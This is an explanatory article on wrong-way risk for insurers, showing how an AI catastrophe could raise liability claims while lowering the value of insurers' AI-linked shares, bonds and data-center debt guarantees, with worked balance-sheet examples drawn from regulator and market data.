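# Wrong-way risk in AI insurance: when a catastrophe also destroys insurers' assets

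## What is wrong-way risk, and why does it matter to someone who buys insurance?

Wrong-way risk is the risk that whoever owes you money is most likely to default when they owe you the most. The term comes from banking, but it applies to any promise to pay later, including an insurance policy. The customer pays a premium today, and whether the insurer can pay a claim later depends on what it owns when the claim arrives.

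Artificial intelligence exposes insurers to losses on both their policies and their investments. They may face claims for harm that AI systems do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by a company that specialises in AI insurance, places most of that exposure inside existing cyber, professional and general liability policies, where nobody has priced it. Insurers also hold shares, bonds and loans, some of which would lose value if the AI boom ended badly. An AI catastrophe is an event that AI causes or enables and whose insured losses are large enough to strain many insurers at once. It could raise claims and reduce the value of insurers' investments in the same period.

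### How an insurer pays its claims

An insurer uses premiums to pay its running costs and to buy assets such as bonds, shares, loans and property, while keeping some cash. Its liabilities are mostly reserves, which are its estimate of what it owes on claims and policies. Despite their name, reserves are not a fund, so the money to pay those debts has to come from the insurer's assets. The amount by which assets exceed liabilities is the surplus, which absorbs unexpected losses.

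US property and casualty insurers, which cover cars, buildings and legal liability, earned $959 billion in premiums in 2025, according to *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), a report by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators. Claims came to $552 billion, the cost of handling them to $86 billion and other expenses to $252 billion, which left about $69 billion. That was the insurers' best underwriting result in more than two decades, but they made more, $112 billion, from investment income and realized gains. They ended the year with a surplus of $1.27 trillion.

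Surplus can shrink because liabilities rise or because assets lose value. Natural disasters cost US insurers roughly $100 billion in 2025, nearly half of it from the Los Angeles wildfires, yet surplus rose to a record because premiums and investments held up. In 2022 surplus fell by $77 billion, mostly because of unrealized losses, even though the industry reported net income of $39 billion. Unrealized losses are falls in the price of assets that an insurer has not sold, and they reduce surplus without reducing net income. The NAIC's *P&C, Title, Life, and Health Industry Snapshots* (2026) put them at $122 billion for the first half of 2022 alone.

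Some kinds of insurers hold much more surplus relative to their assets than others. US health insurers ended 2025 with $229 billion of surplus and $569 billion of assets, a ratio of 40% (NAIC, 2026). Life insurers had $541 billion of surplus and $10.0 trillion of assets, a ratio of just over 5%, according to the NAIC's *U.S. Life and A&H Insurance Industry Analysis Report* (2026). The 5% figure somewhat overstates life insurers' fragility, because some of those assets back contracts whose holders bear the investment losses.

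Insurers also buy insurance. A reinsurer takes a premium from an insurer and in return pays part of its claims. Much of this reinsurance stays within corporate groups. Of the $898 billion in reinsurance premiums that US property and casualty insurers took on in 2025, the NAIC found that 89% came from affiliated companies. Reinsurance from an outside company moves the loss out of the group. But that reinsurer also backs its promises with bonds and shares, and it may have sold similar cover to many insurers hit by the same event. The insurer therefore faces the same risk as its own policyholders, that the catastrophe it bought cover for might leave the seller unable to pay.

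### Where the idea comes from

The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international standards for bank regulation, defines counterparty credit risk as the risk that the other party to a contract (the counterparty) defaults before the contract's final payments. In an ordinary loan, the lender knows roughly how much is at stake. In a derivative, a contract whose value follows a price such as an exchange rate, the amount at stake changes every day, and either side may end up owing the other. A bank therefore doesn't know whether its counterparty will fail or how much it will owe if it does. Banks ordinarily modelled these two uncertainties separately, as the trade publication Risk.net explains in *Wrong way risk*. This works well enough unless the chance of default and the amount owed move together.

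The Asian currency crisis of 1997 and 1998 was an example of wrong-way risk, as the risk executive David Rowe described in GlobalCapital's *Tracking Wrong-Way Exposure* in 2002. Many Asian companies had borrowed in dollars while earning local currency, so they entered currency swaps, contracts that would pay them if their own currency fell. They sensibly chose western banks that such a fall would not much weaken. Many of those banks then passed the risk to Asian financial institutions. When the currencies collapsed, those institutions owed the western banks enormous sums in dollars, just as the collapse was ruining the institutions themselves.

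The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance Regarding Counterparty Credit Risk Management* in February 1999, in response to losses from that crisis and from the market turmoil of 1998. Among other things, it told examiners to check whether banks were building stress tests that captured how market risk and credit risk interact. US regulators later wrote in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Counterparty Credit Risk Management* that wrong-way risk had caused major losses at banks.

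### General and specific wrong-way risk

The Basel Committee distinguishes two kinds of wrong-way risk. General wrong-way risk arises when the counterparties' probability of default rises with "general market risk factors", such as share prices or interest rates. The amount owed must also rise with these factors, though the definition doesn't state this. Specific wrong-way risk arises when the amount owed and the probability of default rise together because of the nature of the transaction.

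A homeowner who fears a fall in house prices could face the general kind of wrong-way risk. Suppose a local builder promises to buy the house at today's price at any time in the next five years. If the market slumps, the promise becomes valuable, but the slump also makes the builder more likely to go bankrupt. A promise from another builder would help little, since the slump hurts them all.

Specific wrong-way risk can arise in an employee's pay. Suppose an employee takes part of their salary in the employer's shares, and the employer promises to buy them back at $50 each. If the firm gets into trouble and the shares drop to $5, the promise is worth $45 a share on paper, but the firm may be unable to pay. This is an everyday version of the Basel Committee's (2020) example of a company that sells put options (rights to sell at a fixed price) on its own stock. Here, a guarantee of the $50 from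 any healthy, unconnected company would have solved the problem.

Rowe thought wrong-way exposure was the exception. He argued in GlobalCapital that most companies that use derivatives are hedging, so the event that ruins them is usually one that makes their contracts pay out to them, and a bank is not harmed when a company it owes money to fails. The risk depends on which side of the contract a company takes. In *Counterparty Risk FAQ*, Brigo (2011) imagines an airline that has agreed to pay a bank the market price of oil and receive a fixed price. If oil soars, the airline owes the bank more just as its fuel bill is driving it towards default. An airline hedging its fuel costs would take the opposite side, and the danger to the bank would disappear.

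Rowe's argument reassures the bank, but a policyholder is in the hedger's position. The Asian companies went to western banks to find someone who could still pay after a disaster, and a policyholder needs the same.

### The policyholder as a creditor

A policyholder with a valid claim is a creditor of the insurer, but has less protection than a bank would normally demand. A bank can limit how much a counterparty can owe it and require collateral, with more added daily as the debt grows. Someone with an ordinary insurance policy pays the premium in advance, holds no collateral, and may go from being owed nothing to being owed the policy's full limit within hours.

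The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), a set of guidelines that lists insurance companies among the leveraged counterparties banks should watch, warns that collateral can lose value as the counterparty nears default. An insurer's invested assets play much the same role for a policyholder as collateral does for a bank, because they back the insurer's promise to pay, though the policyholder has to share them with everyone else the insurer owes. The guidelines add that the danger is greatest where heavy borrowing or a concentrated portfolio ties a firm's solvency to its investments, and they cite the collapses of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the investment firm Archegos. Most insurers are far more cautious than either firm, but an insurer with a thin surplus and a portfolio full of related assets has some of the same weakness.

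Ordinary insurance has very little wrong-way risk. One house fire is unrelated to whether the insurer is solvent, and an insurer with a million such policies can predict its claims quite well. Accumulation risk, where one event such as a hurricane produces claims on many policies at once, is more dangerous. A hurricane greatly reduces an insurer's surplus, but it usually leaves the world's bond and share prices about where they were, so the insurer can sell assets at a decent price to pay claims. If an AI catastrophe also shook financial markets, the insurer could no longer count on getting that price.

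Someone who buys insurance could face both kinds of wrong-way risk that the Basel Committee distinguishes. General wrong-way risk arises when, for example, a market crash weakens every insurer, so shopping around for a stronger company gives limited protection. An insurer has specific wrong-way risk if it guarantees a data-center developer's debt and also owns that developer's bonds. If the developer fails, the guarantee falls due and the bonds lose their value at the same time.

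### A worked example

Suppose an insurer has $30 billion of assets and $17.5 billion of ordinary liabilities. Its surplus is $12.5 billion, or 42% of assets, which is about the same share as the health insurers have and far more than the life insurers have. Then an AI catastrophe brings $8 billion of new claims, or the insurer's assets lose 25% of their market value, or both.

| Case | Assets ($bn) | Owed ($bn) | Surplus ($bn) | Paid per dollar owed |
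|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 30.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 | $1.00 |
| AI claims only | 30.0 | 25.5 | 4.5 | $1.00 |
| Fall in assets only | 22.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 | $1.00 |
| Both | 22.5 | 25.5 | −3.0 | $0.88 |

The insurer's capital cushion of $12.5 billion could absorb either $8 billion in claims or $7.5 billion in investment losses. If both happen together, the losses total $15.5 billion and the insurer becomes insolvent. A manager who tested the company against each loss separately would have missed this danger, because the company would have passed both tests.

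If all creditors receive the same percentage of what the insurer owes them, each gets about 88% ($22.5 billion divided by $25.5 billion). This is the recovery rate, the share of a valid claim that the policyholder finally receives. A business with a $10 million claim gets about $8.8 million, even if the claim is for a warehouse fire that had nothing to do with AI, because the insurer pays all these claims from the same assets.

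This simplified example assumes that everything happens on one day, but liability claims can take years to settle. Asset prices may recover in that time, or the insurer may have to sell while they are low. The example also assumes that all creditors rank equally, though the law often puts policyholders ahead of others. The assumed 25% fall is harsh for a company that owns mostly high-grade bonds.

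It also leaves out reinsurance, which could change the result. If a reinsurer owed $3 billion of the AI claims and paid in full, the insurer could pay all its debts with nothing left over. If the reinsurer were in the same financial condition as the insurer and paid 88 cents on the dollar, the insurer's creditors would receive nearly 99% of what they were owed. Reinsurance still helps a lot if the reinsurer is no worse off than the insurer.

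Trout and colleagues offer some support for the claim that an AI catastrophe would cause some insurance policies to pay less than they promise. They argue that a loss of confidence in AI, whether from a catastrophic failure, a regulatory shock or disappointing returns, could set off a violent market correction, and that even insurers with no direct AI exposure would be affected through their investments. They do not model the size of those losses or make the stronger claim that policies would become worthless because the assets behind them had collapsed.

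It takes a much smaller loss to leave an insurer unable to pay in full than to leave it unable to pay anything. With $8 billion of AI claims, the example insurer can no longer pay its creditors in full once its assets fall by more than 15%. Creditors would receive only half of what they are owed if assets fell by 57.5%, or if assets fell by 25% and AI claims reached $27.5 billion. They would receive nothing only if every bond, share, loan and building the company owns became worthless.

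## How much of what insurers own and guarantee depends on AI?

US property and casualty insurers depend on AI mainly through the shares they own, and life insurers mainly through bonds and private loans. By a rough estimate, AI-related shares and bonds make up about 12% of property and casualty insurers' investments and 7% of life insurers', though a few life insurers hold far more. Some insurers have also guaranteed loans to data centers that run AI, and would face claims if the borrowers defaulted.

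### What insurers own

US insurers held $9.6 trillion of cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to *U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion*, a report from the NAIC's capital markets bureau (Wong and Vento, 2026). Nearly all of it belonged to life insurers and to property and casualty insurers, which invest quite differently from each other.

| Asset | Property and casualty ($bn) | Share | Life ($bn) | Share |
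|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 1,522 | 49% | 4,000 | 66% |
| Common shares | 1,006 | 32% | 245 | 4% |
| Mortgage loans | 34 | 1% | 833 | 14% |
| Cash and short-term investments | 300 | 10% | 216 | 4% |
| Other long-term investments, such as private equity and hedge funds | 192 | 6% | 415 | 7% |
| Property owned directly | 13 | under 1% | 22 | under 1% |
| Everything else | 29 | 1% | 366 | 6% |
| Total | 3,095 | | 6,097 | |

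Property and casualty insurers may have to pay large claims at short notice, so they keep more cash than life insurers do. They also have enough surplus to take some risk in the stock market. Life insurers owe money decades from now and match those debts with long-term bonds and mortgages.

The 32% for shares overstates property and casualty insurers' exposure to the stock market, because about half of it is shares in other companies in the insurer's own group. The NAIC puts shares in outside companies at 18% of the sector's investments, or roughly $560 billion. Berkshire Hathaway, a very large investor, also distorts the average. Woleben and Zawacki (2026), in *2026 US Insurance Investments Market Report*, excluded it and found that the rest of the sector had 69% of its money in bonds and 16% in shares.

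Corporate bonds make up about 54% of life insurers' bond holdings, or $2.2 trillion, according to Woleben and Zawacki. Another 27%, or $1.1 trillion, is in asset-backed securities, which are bonds paid from the income on a pool of loans, leases or other assets. Governments and other borrowers account for the remaining 19%. Property and casualty insurers split their holdings roughly equally between government and corporate issuers.

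Few of these bonds are the kind investors buy for safety in a crash. Wong (2025), in *U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Rise Over 5%*, found that US government bonds made up 6.7% of the whole industry's bonds at the end of 2024, and state and city bonds another 8%. However, 95% of the industry's bonds were investment grade, meaning that rating agencies consider default unlikely. That was the highest share since 2007.

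Private credit, meaning loans and privately placed bonds that do not trade publicly, is harder to count, and estimates of insurers' holdings depend on the definition used. S&P Global points out that insurers report to the NAIC by type of asset, not by how a loan came about, so analysts have to look for the identifying numbers that privately placed securities carry. By that method, private placements were 23.4% of US insurers' bonds in 2025, up from 18.3% in 2021. Woleben and Zawacki count privately placed bonds as 48.4% of life insurers' bonds and 23.2% of property and casualty insurers', or about 41% of the two sectors' bonds together. Powell and Morris (2026), in *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, use a narrower definition that includes only direct loans and non-mortgage structured debt whose ratings are unpublished.

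In Woleben and Zawacki's series, the life insurers' share rose steeply from 37.4% five years earlier. The trend extends beyond the US. *Insurers' increasing investments in private credit* (2025), from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), describes life insurers allocating more to private credit and other alternative assets.

There is less detail on reinsurers. The NAIC follows 21 US companies whose main business is reinsurance, but it doesn't break down their investments by type. They ended 2025 with $125 billion of liquid assets, $116 billion of liabilities on the NAIC's adjusted measure and $66.5 billion of surplus. Their liabilities equalled 92.5% of their liquid assets, against 75.7% for the whole property and casualty industry, so these reinsurers, which other insurers rely on after a disaster, have somewhat less in liquid assets relative to what they owe.

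### How much of it is AI?

Because none of these categories is labelled AI, estimating insurers' exposure to it means working out how much of each category would lose value if AI companies did.

Voya, an asset manager that invests for insurers, reported in its commentary *Insurance Themes* that AI-related companies made up around 49% of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, at the end of May 2026. That definition must be broad enough to include companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which would still have large businesses if demand for AI collapsed. Voya also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, which could raise the percentage.

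The shares insurers own seem to perform much like the S&P 500. Wong calculated that insurers' publicly traded shares in outside companies rose 20% in 2024, while the index returned 23%, and suggested that insurers may prefer more conservative companies. Applying AI's weight in the index to insurers' portfolios therefore probably overstates their AI exposure a little.

Insurers' assets have also come to depend on AI through bonds. Technology companies used to pay for most of their investment from profits, but building data centers now costs more than many of them want to fund that way. In June 2026, Voya estimated that AI-related debt made up over 15% of the US investment-grade bond market. Forecasts for new AI-related borrowing that year reached more than half a trillion dollars. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes the same companies selling more bonds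 in euros, so European insurers are exposed too.

The rough figures below apply these weights to the two sectors. They assume that insurers' holdings match the market and that half of property and casualty insurers' bonds are corporate, the highest share consistent with Woleben and Zawacki's split.

| | Property and casualty | Life |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related shares (49% of shares) | $273bn | $120bn |
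| AI-related corporate bonds (15% of corporate bonds) | $114bn | $323bn |
| Total | $387bn | $443bn |
| As a share of investments | 12% | 7% |
| As a share of surplus | 31% | 82% |

The bond figures are probably too high. Insurers tend to keep bonds until they mature, so many of their bonds predate the AI boom. But the estimate leaves out most asset-backed securities, mortgages and private equity funds, some of which also depend on AI.

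If AI-related shares lost half their value and AI-related bonds lost 10%, property and casualty insurers would lose about $148 billion, or 12% of their surplus. That is nearly twice the fall in surplus in 2022, but it would leave surplus only slightly below its level at the end of 2024. A crash of that size would probably drag down other shares too. If all the shares these insurers own in outside companies lost half their value, the loss would be nearly $280 billion, or 22% of surplus. That would be serious, but the sector as a whole would still be well able to pay claims.

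Life insurers would lose about $92 billion in the first case, a smaller amount but a larger share of their surplus (17%). Much of the loss would not appear in their accounts at first, because US rules let insurers carry most good-quality bonds at roughly the purchase price rather than the current price. Insurers would realize this loss if the borrowers defaulted or if they had to sell the bonds.

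These are averages, and an individual insurer might own no technology shares at all or a great many.

### How one company can reach an insurer several ways

Data center debt usually depends on a tenant, even when the tenant hasn't borrowed anything. In a typical deal, a developer sets up a company to own one data center. A technology company signs a lease, the new company borrows against the future rent, and insurers buy the bonds. If the tenant can leave early, or the building is finished late, the rent may stop before the investors are repaid. By then, newer equipment may have made the data center less attractive to anyone else.

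Moody's estimated in February 2026 that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and Microsoft had together signed up to $662 billion of lease obligations tied to data centers (PropertyCasualty360, 2026). Insurers own little property themselves, so they are exposed to these leases mostly through bonds and mortgages that are repaid from the rent. Some of the leases let tenants leave early, which is one reason the NAIC is reviewing data-center ratings.

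Voya gives Meta as an example of how exposure to one company can build up. An insurer could own Meta's shares, its ordinary bonds, privately placed debt for a Meta data center, and a share of the financing for the chips inside it. Four investment teams might have made those purchases, each within its own limit, without anyone noticing the insurer's total exposure to Meta.

If Meta ran into trouble, these four investments would lose different amounts. Shareholders, who are repaid after ordinary bondholders, could lose nearly everything. The data center's lenders have a claim on a building that another company might rent, and those who financed the chips have a claim on equipment that may go out of date in a few years. But all four investments would fall in value together, so the insurer is less diversified than its list of holdings suggests.

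AI companies also depend on one another. The ECB warns that they are adding debt and that "circular financing", in which AI companies fund their customers' purchases, makes the true demand for AI hard to gauge. For example, a chipmaker might invest in an AI developer that uses the money to rent computers containing that chipmaker's chips from a third company. An insurer that owned bonds from all three companies would be exposed to roughly the same risk through each of them.

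### Why a few life insurers hold so much data-center debt

Barclays analysts estimated in October 2026 that US life insurers held about 15% of publicly traded data-center credit. They also estimated that the holdings of Athene, which sells annuities (contracts that pay an income in retirement) and belongs to the investment firm Apollo, equaled 105% of its statutory surplus. These figures became public through a news aggregator, so they deserve some caution until Barclays' method is available.

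Life insurers' 15% share of the public market in data-center credit is modest relative to their total investments. Even if that market were worth $500 billion, about as much as forecasters expected all AI-related borrowers to raise in 2026, life insurers' share would be $75 billion, or just over 1% of their investments. But the 15% excludes private deals, where life insurers do much of their lending.

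Athene's 105% ratio of data-center debt to surplus looks alarming partly because life insurers hold so little surplus. The industry's average surplus is 5.4% of total assets, so an average life insurer would reach the same ratio with under 6% of its assets in data-center debt. If that debt lost 20% of its value, the insurer would lose about a fifth of its surplus. The debt would have to lose 95% of its value to wipe out the surplus on its own, which is unlikely for loans secured on buildings and leases. But Athene would have other losses in an AI crash, and a life insurer usually gets into serious difficulty well before its surplus reaches zero.

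Some life insurers hold many more AI-related assets than average because large asset managers find investments for them. Apollo, one such manager, put about $38 billion into infrastructure, digital platforms and computing capacity between 2022 and 2025, according to Milliman, an actuarial consultancy. Milliman suggests that borrowers who once went to regional banks to fund such projects may now go to large asset managers, which can draw on the balance sheets of partner insurers. An insurer with such a partner sees many more data-center deals than one that buys bonds on the open market, and the asset manager may earn fees for arranging them.

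Private deals are also large and hard to divide. Voya counts several AI-related private placements of more than $10 billion each, and an insurer must lend a large sum to be an important lender in one of them. Moody's Ratings (2025) found that some life insurers already had large exposures to single private credit investments at the end of 2024. It also named data-center securitizations, which turn rents or loans into bonds, as a growth area.

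Outsiders can't easily tell how large this exposure is. Insurance Business' *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* reported that a Federal Reserve staff note described partnerships between life insurers and asset managers as opaque structures that obscure how much both sides have borrowed. Measuring exposure against surplus can also mislead when a group operates in several countries, because $1 billion of data-center bonds looks much larger next to the surplus of one US subsidiary than next to the capital of the whole group.

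### Do the same insurers face both losses?

Property and casualty insurers would probably pay most of the claims from an AI catastrophe, through cyber, professional and general liability policies, but life insurers hold most of the data-center debt that insurers own. Life insurers own about 85% of the privately placed bonds that the two sectors hold, on Woleben and Zawacki's figures, and 96% of the industry's mortgage loans. If data-center debt collapsed, most of insurers' losses on it would fall on companies that have never sold a cyber policy.

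The claim that AI policies would become worthless depends largely on whether the insurers that owe AI claims also own the assets a catastrophe would damage. A hospital with cyber cover from a property and casualty insurer has no claim on a life insurer's assets, so a life insurer's losses don't directly reduce what the hospital receives. A life insurer that provides annuities may own plenty of data-center debt, but it doesn't owe its annuity holders more when an AI system wipes a company's records. It would face both asset losses and higher claims if the catastrophe killed many people.

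Property and casualty insurers hold 77% of the common shares owned by US insurers. An ordinary stock-market crash is therefore a bigger threat to a liability policyholder's insurer than a default in private credit. This is general wrong-way risk, though insurers with few shares would suffer less. An insurer can at least sell listed shares in a day, even if the price is poor.

Several links between the two kinds of insurers narrow the gap. Some groups own both. Each insurer in a group is normally a separate company with its own assets and surplus, and regulators limit how much one can pay out to help another. A casualty insurer can therefore survive the failure of a life insurer in the same group, but it may no longer be able to get more capital from the parent. If the casualty insurer owns the life insurer, losses on bad data-center loans would also reduce its own surplus directly. Shares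 in affiliated companies of all kinds make up 15% of property and casualty insurers' investments. AIG's troubles in 2008 also came from elsewhere in its group.

Many offshore reinsurers specialise in annuities and life policies, so their failure would hurt life insurers but not most cyber insurers. US life insurers had passed on $2.1 trillion of reserves to reinsurers by 2023, up from $500 billion in 2017, and offshore reinsurers had taken 40% of the risk, according to Bank for International Settlements research quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *How Leveraged Are Bermuda Triangle Life Insurers?*

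The link is tighter at large reinsurers such as Munich Re and Swiss Re, which cover both life and casualty risks. The 21 US reinsurers that the NAIC follows are exposed to liability claims, since three liability lines brought in about 39% of the premiums they took from unaffiliated insurers in 2025. If such a reinsurer had also invested heavily in AI, a casualty insurer that relied on it could be left short of money even if its own bonds were sound.

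Shared holdings are probably the most important link between the two kinds of insurers. Both own bonds from the same technology companies, so both would lose money if those bonds fell, and forced selling by one could reduce the value of the other's bonds. Private bonds were also a record 23.2% of property and casualty insurers' bond holdings.

A casualty insurer might both insure a data center and lend to it. *Evolving Data Center Landscape Requires Insurer Innovation*, by the insurance rating agency AM Best, lists the cover that data centers need, including protection for damage during construction and for income lost in a shutdown, and notes that insurers may also have exposure through private credit. If such a building burned down, the insurer would lose less than the claim and the loan combined, because the payout would repair the building or replace the lost rent and so help repay the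 loan. The loan would be at greater risk if the tenant stopped needing the building, because property insurance doesn't cover a fall in demand for AI and no payout would help repay it.

Some analysts think the worry about private credit is overdone. *Private Credit and Life Insurer Solvency*, by KBRA, an agency that rates private debt, argues that owning private credit does not by itself put an insurer at risk of insolvency, and that a rating is not weaker merely because it is unpublished. KBRA also thinks critics have gone well beyond their evidence in accusing investment firms that own life insurers of using them to take on large amounts of risky loans.

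This argument has considerable merit. Lenders in private deals can often negotiate better protection than buyers of public bonds, and a life insurer that owes money in 20 years can usually wait for a loan to recover. The argument doesn't depend on trusting KBRA, which earns part of its income from the ratings it defends. Private loans to a hundred unrelated companies may well be safer than public bonds from five AI companies. But wrong-way risk depends on whether the loans would fail together, and in the same year as the claims. An average rating is little help in judging that, and data-center debt is too new to have been through a severe downturn.

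### Insurers that guarantee AI debt

Insurers can also lose money on data-center loans they don't own if they sell credit insurance to the lender. The bank pays the insurer a premium and can claim an agreed part of its loss if the borrower defaults. Regulators let the bank hold less capital against the insured part, so it can lend more.

In October 2026, Barclays was seeking this kind of cover on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026). The talks were exploratory, and Barclays had not settled the size or timing of any deal. HSBC was in preliminary talks with insurers about a series of project loans, some for AI infrastructure, according to *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (Beinsure, 2026), which cited Bloomberg. HSBC had earlier gauged insurers'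 interest in a portfolio consisting only of data-center loans. Deutsche Bank had considered transferring the risk of €2 billion of project loans.

Insurers may not want to take on much more of the banks' data center risk. Duarte and Shaw report that in a survey the broker Willis Towers Watson released in May 2026, several credit insurers said they were "approaching sector limits or are already full on data center exposure". A sector limit is the most an insurer will risk on one industry, so the survey shows that credit insurers have already taken on a lot of this risk and that some are refusing more. Demand for the cover is still likely to grow. McKinsey expects the world to spend $6.7 trillion on data centers by 2030, and a measure of Meta's credit risk reached a record in October as investors worried about how much more it would borrow.

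Credit insurance weakens the separation between life and casualty insurers because non-life insurers generally sell it. An insurer that guarantees a data-center loan may well also sell cyber and liability policies. If an AI catastrophe led customers or governments to abandon AI services, that insurer could face liability claims from the victims and credit claims from the banks, even if it had never bought a data-center bond.

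If the guarantor also owns similar debt, the bank has specific wrong-way risk. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of surplus guarantees $200 million of the bank's loans to a data-center developer and also owns $100 million of the developer's bonds. The developer defaults, and all its lenders eventually recover 60 cents on the dollar. The insurer pays the bank $80 million and loses $40 million on its own bonds, so the default costs it $120 million. If it had put the $100 million into government bonds, it would have lost $80 million.

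An insurer with $1 billion of surplus can afford either loss. But suppose it has made the same arrangement with ten developers who all rent to one technology company, and that company walks away from its leases. The ten defaults cost the insurer $1.2 billion, and it becomes insolvent. If it had held government bonds instead of the developers' bonds, it would have lost $800 million and still had $200 million of surplus. Whether the banks are paid in full therefore depends on the insurer's investments, even though each guarantee looked sound when the bank bought it.

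The danger is smaller when another company in the guarantor's group owns the debt. If a life insurer's data-center bonds go bad, the losses don't reduce the surplus of a credit insurer owned by the same parent, but they leave the parent less able to support the credit insurer just as the banks are making their claims. A bank that checks only the credit insurer's own investments would miss this risk.

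Banks also pass on loan losses through deals called significant risk transfers (SRTs). In a funded deal, investors hand over cash at the start, and the bank can keep some of it if loans go bad. In an unfunded deal, an insurer only promises to pay, so the bank relies on the insurer's assets as any other policyholder does. In October 2026, the European Union was considering stricter rules for this riskier kind of insurance (Duarte, 2026, *EU Officials Propose Guardrails for Insurers Participating in Unfunded SRTs*).

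For now the sums are small relative to the insurance industry. Barclays' $10 billion is less than 1% of the surplus of US property and casualty insurers, and a total loss on every loan is very unlikely. But only a limited number of insurers sell this cover, many of them outside the US, and they are exposed to the same few technology companies. To gauge one insurer's exposure, a policyholder would have to ask how much data-center debt it owns and how much it has guaranteed, and add the two.

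## How could one AI event raise claims and sink assets together?

An AI accident would raise claims by harming policyholders. It could also reduce the value of insurers' investments by damaging companies, frightening investors or leading governments to restrict AI. The two losses would rarely be the same size. A cyberattack or a faulty model would bring many claims but might do only modest harm to investments. If the AI boom collapsed, insurers would lose heavily on their investments but face fewer claims. Insurers have most to fear from an accident severe enough to end the boom, because it would cause large losses of both kinds.

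### The argument that no insurer could escape

Trout and colleagues expect a loss of confidence in AI, whatever its cause, to hurt every insurer, because the US economy is so heavily invested in the technology. They cite an estimate that the leading AI companies account for about three quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched in 2022. If confidence collapsed, share prices would fall, lenders would lend less, and no insurer could fully protect itself.

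This conclusion is hard to dispute but quite weak. An insurer with all its money in short-term government bonds would lose very little, while one with a fifth of its money in shares might lose a tenth of its assets. Trout and colleagues support the conclusion by citing other work rather than by building their own model.

Their argument also covers cases that aren't wrong-way risk. If AI profits disappoint, insurers lose money on the shares they own, but this doesn't cause insured losses, such as a hospital losing its patient records. Insurers face a double loss only if the event that harms policyholders also unsettles investors, or if investors' panic itself leads to claims.

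### How the losses would spread

Claims would usually come before asset losses. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, describes six families of AI events defined by CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. They include legal disputes over how a company built its model, bad automated decisions, physical accidents and supplier failures. One such legal dispute, over pirated books in Anthropic's training data, ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. Together, the six families could trigger cyber, general liability and professional liability policies, as well as directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which pays when shareholders sue a company's managers.

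Physical damage could cost more. Replacing a modern data-center campus can cost about $50 billion, according to Swiss Re's *More correlated and concentrated insurance risks*, and Texas and Virginia have over 40% of current and planned US capacity. Both states are prone to storms and floods. If insurers had covered one such campus in full, its destruction would cost them half as much as all the natural disasters of 2025. But investors would learn nothing about whether AI is profitable from a storm in Virginia, so it would probably do little harm to insurers' other investments.

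Insurers don't pay for all the losses from an AI event, because policies have limits and many victims have no cover. But the uninsured losses fall on companies whose shares and bonds insurers own, so an insurer still bears a small part of them as an investor.

Investors would also reconsider what AI companies are worth. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years, so it can drop sharply before profits change. Suppose a company earns $10 a share and its shares cost $300, or 30 times earnings. If an accident makes investors willing to pay only 24 times earnings, the price falls 20%, to $240, with no change in earnings.

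An accident at one AI developer might help its rivals, because customers could switch to them. But if a government responded by halting a class of models, every developer would suffer, along with the chipmakers and data-center owners that supply them. An insurer with shares in all these companies could lose more from the government's response than from the accident.

Some investors would then have to sell because prices had fallen. Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, warns that a 5–7% fall could grow to 15–20% as trend-following funds, options dealers and investors who had borrowed to buy shares all sold at once.

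Losses on AI debt would take longer to appear. Suppose a data center earns $100 million a year in rent after expenses, and buyers of such buildings expect a 6% return. The data center is worth about $1.67 billion, and its owner has borrowed $1.1 billion against it at 6% interest. If demand for AI then drops, the rent falls to $70 million, and buyers want an 8% return, the building is worth only $875 million.

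The owner can still pay the $66 million in annual interest, so it doesn't default at first. But when the loan comes due, no lender will advance $1.1 billion against a building worth $875 million. If the owner defaults and the lenders sell the building, they recover about 80 cents on the dollar. An insurer that had guaranteed the loan would then owe a claim, perhaps years after the accident. If the tenant had left altogether, the owner would have defaulted within months.

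Insurers could deepen the slump by withdrawing cover. After a disaster that their premiums did not account for, they tend to exclude similar losses from new policies, and many companies cannot borrow or build without insurance. Trout and colleagues cite the attacks of September 11, 2001 as a precedent, and put their cost at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for deaths and property damage. Fear caused most of the rest, but insurers added to it by excluding terrorism. Airlines and developers could no longer meet the insurance terms of their loans, which grounded planes and halted major construction projects.

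Trout and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP. The total cost would then be at least 20 times the direct damage, compared with less than three times for the September 11 attacks. The comparison with terrorism therefore doesn't support so large an estimate by itself. The estimate depends more on cyber scenarios, in which distrust of technology holds back the economy for years.

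Withdrawing cover would hurt insurers through their investments. Companies that could not get insurance would earn less, and some would default on bonds that insurers own. The withdrawal would not add to claims on policies already sold, and the higher premiums that usually follow a disaster would help insurers rebuild their surplus.

### Would insurers have to sell at the same time?

An insurer that needs cash for claims, or that has to take less risk after losing surplus, may have to sell assets such as bonds at a poor price. If other insurers are selling the same bonds, the price falls further and they all lose money.

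*Assessing Life Insurers' Interconnectedness Through Corporate Credit Investments* (Meisenzahl, Polacek and Overpeck, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites earlier research on the 2008 crisis, which found that insurers with similar portfolios were more likely to sell the same corporate bonds, and that this amplified the price changes. Privately placed bonds could fall even further in price in a forced sale. Life insurers already own the majority of most issues, so a seller may struggle to find a buyer outside the industry.

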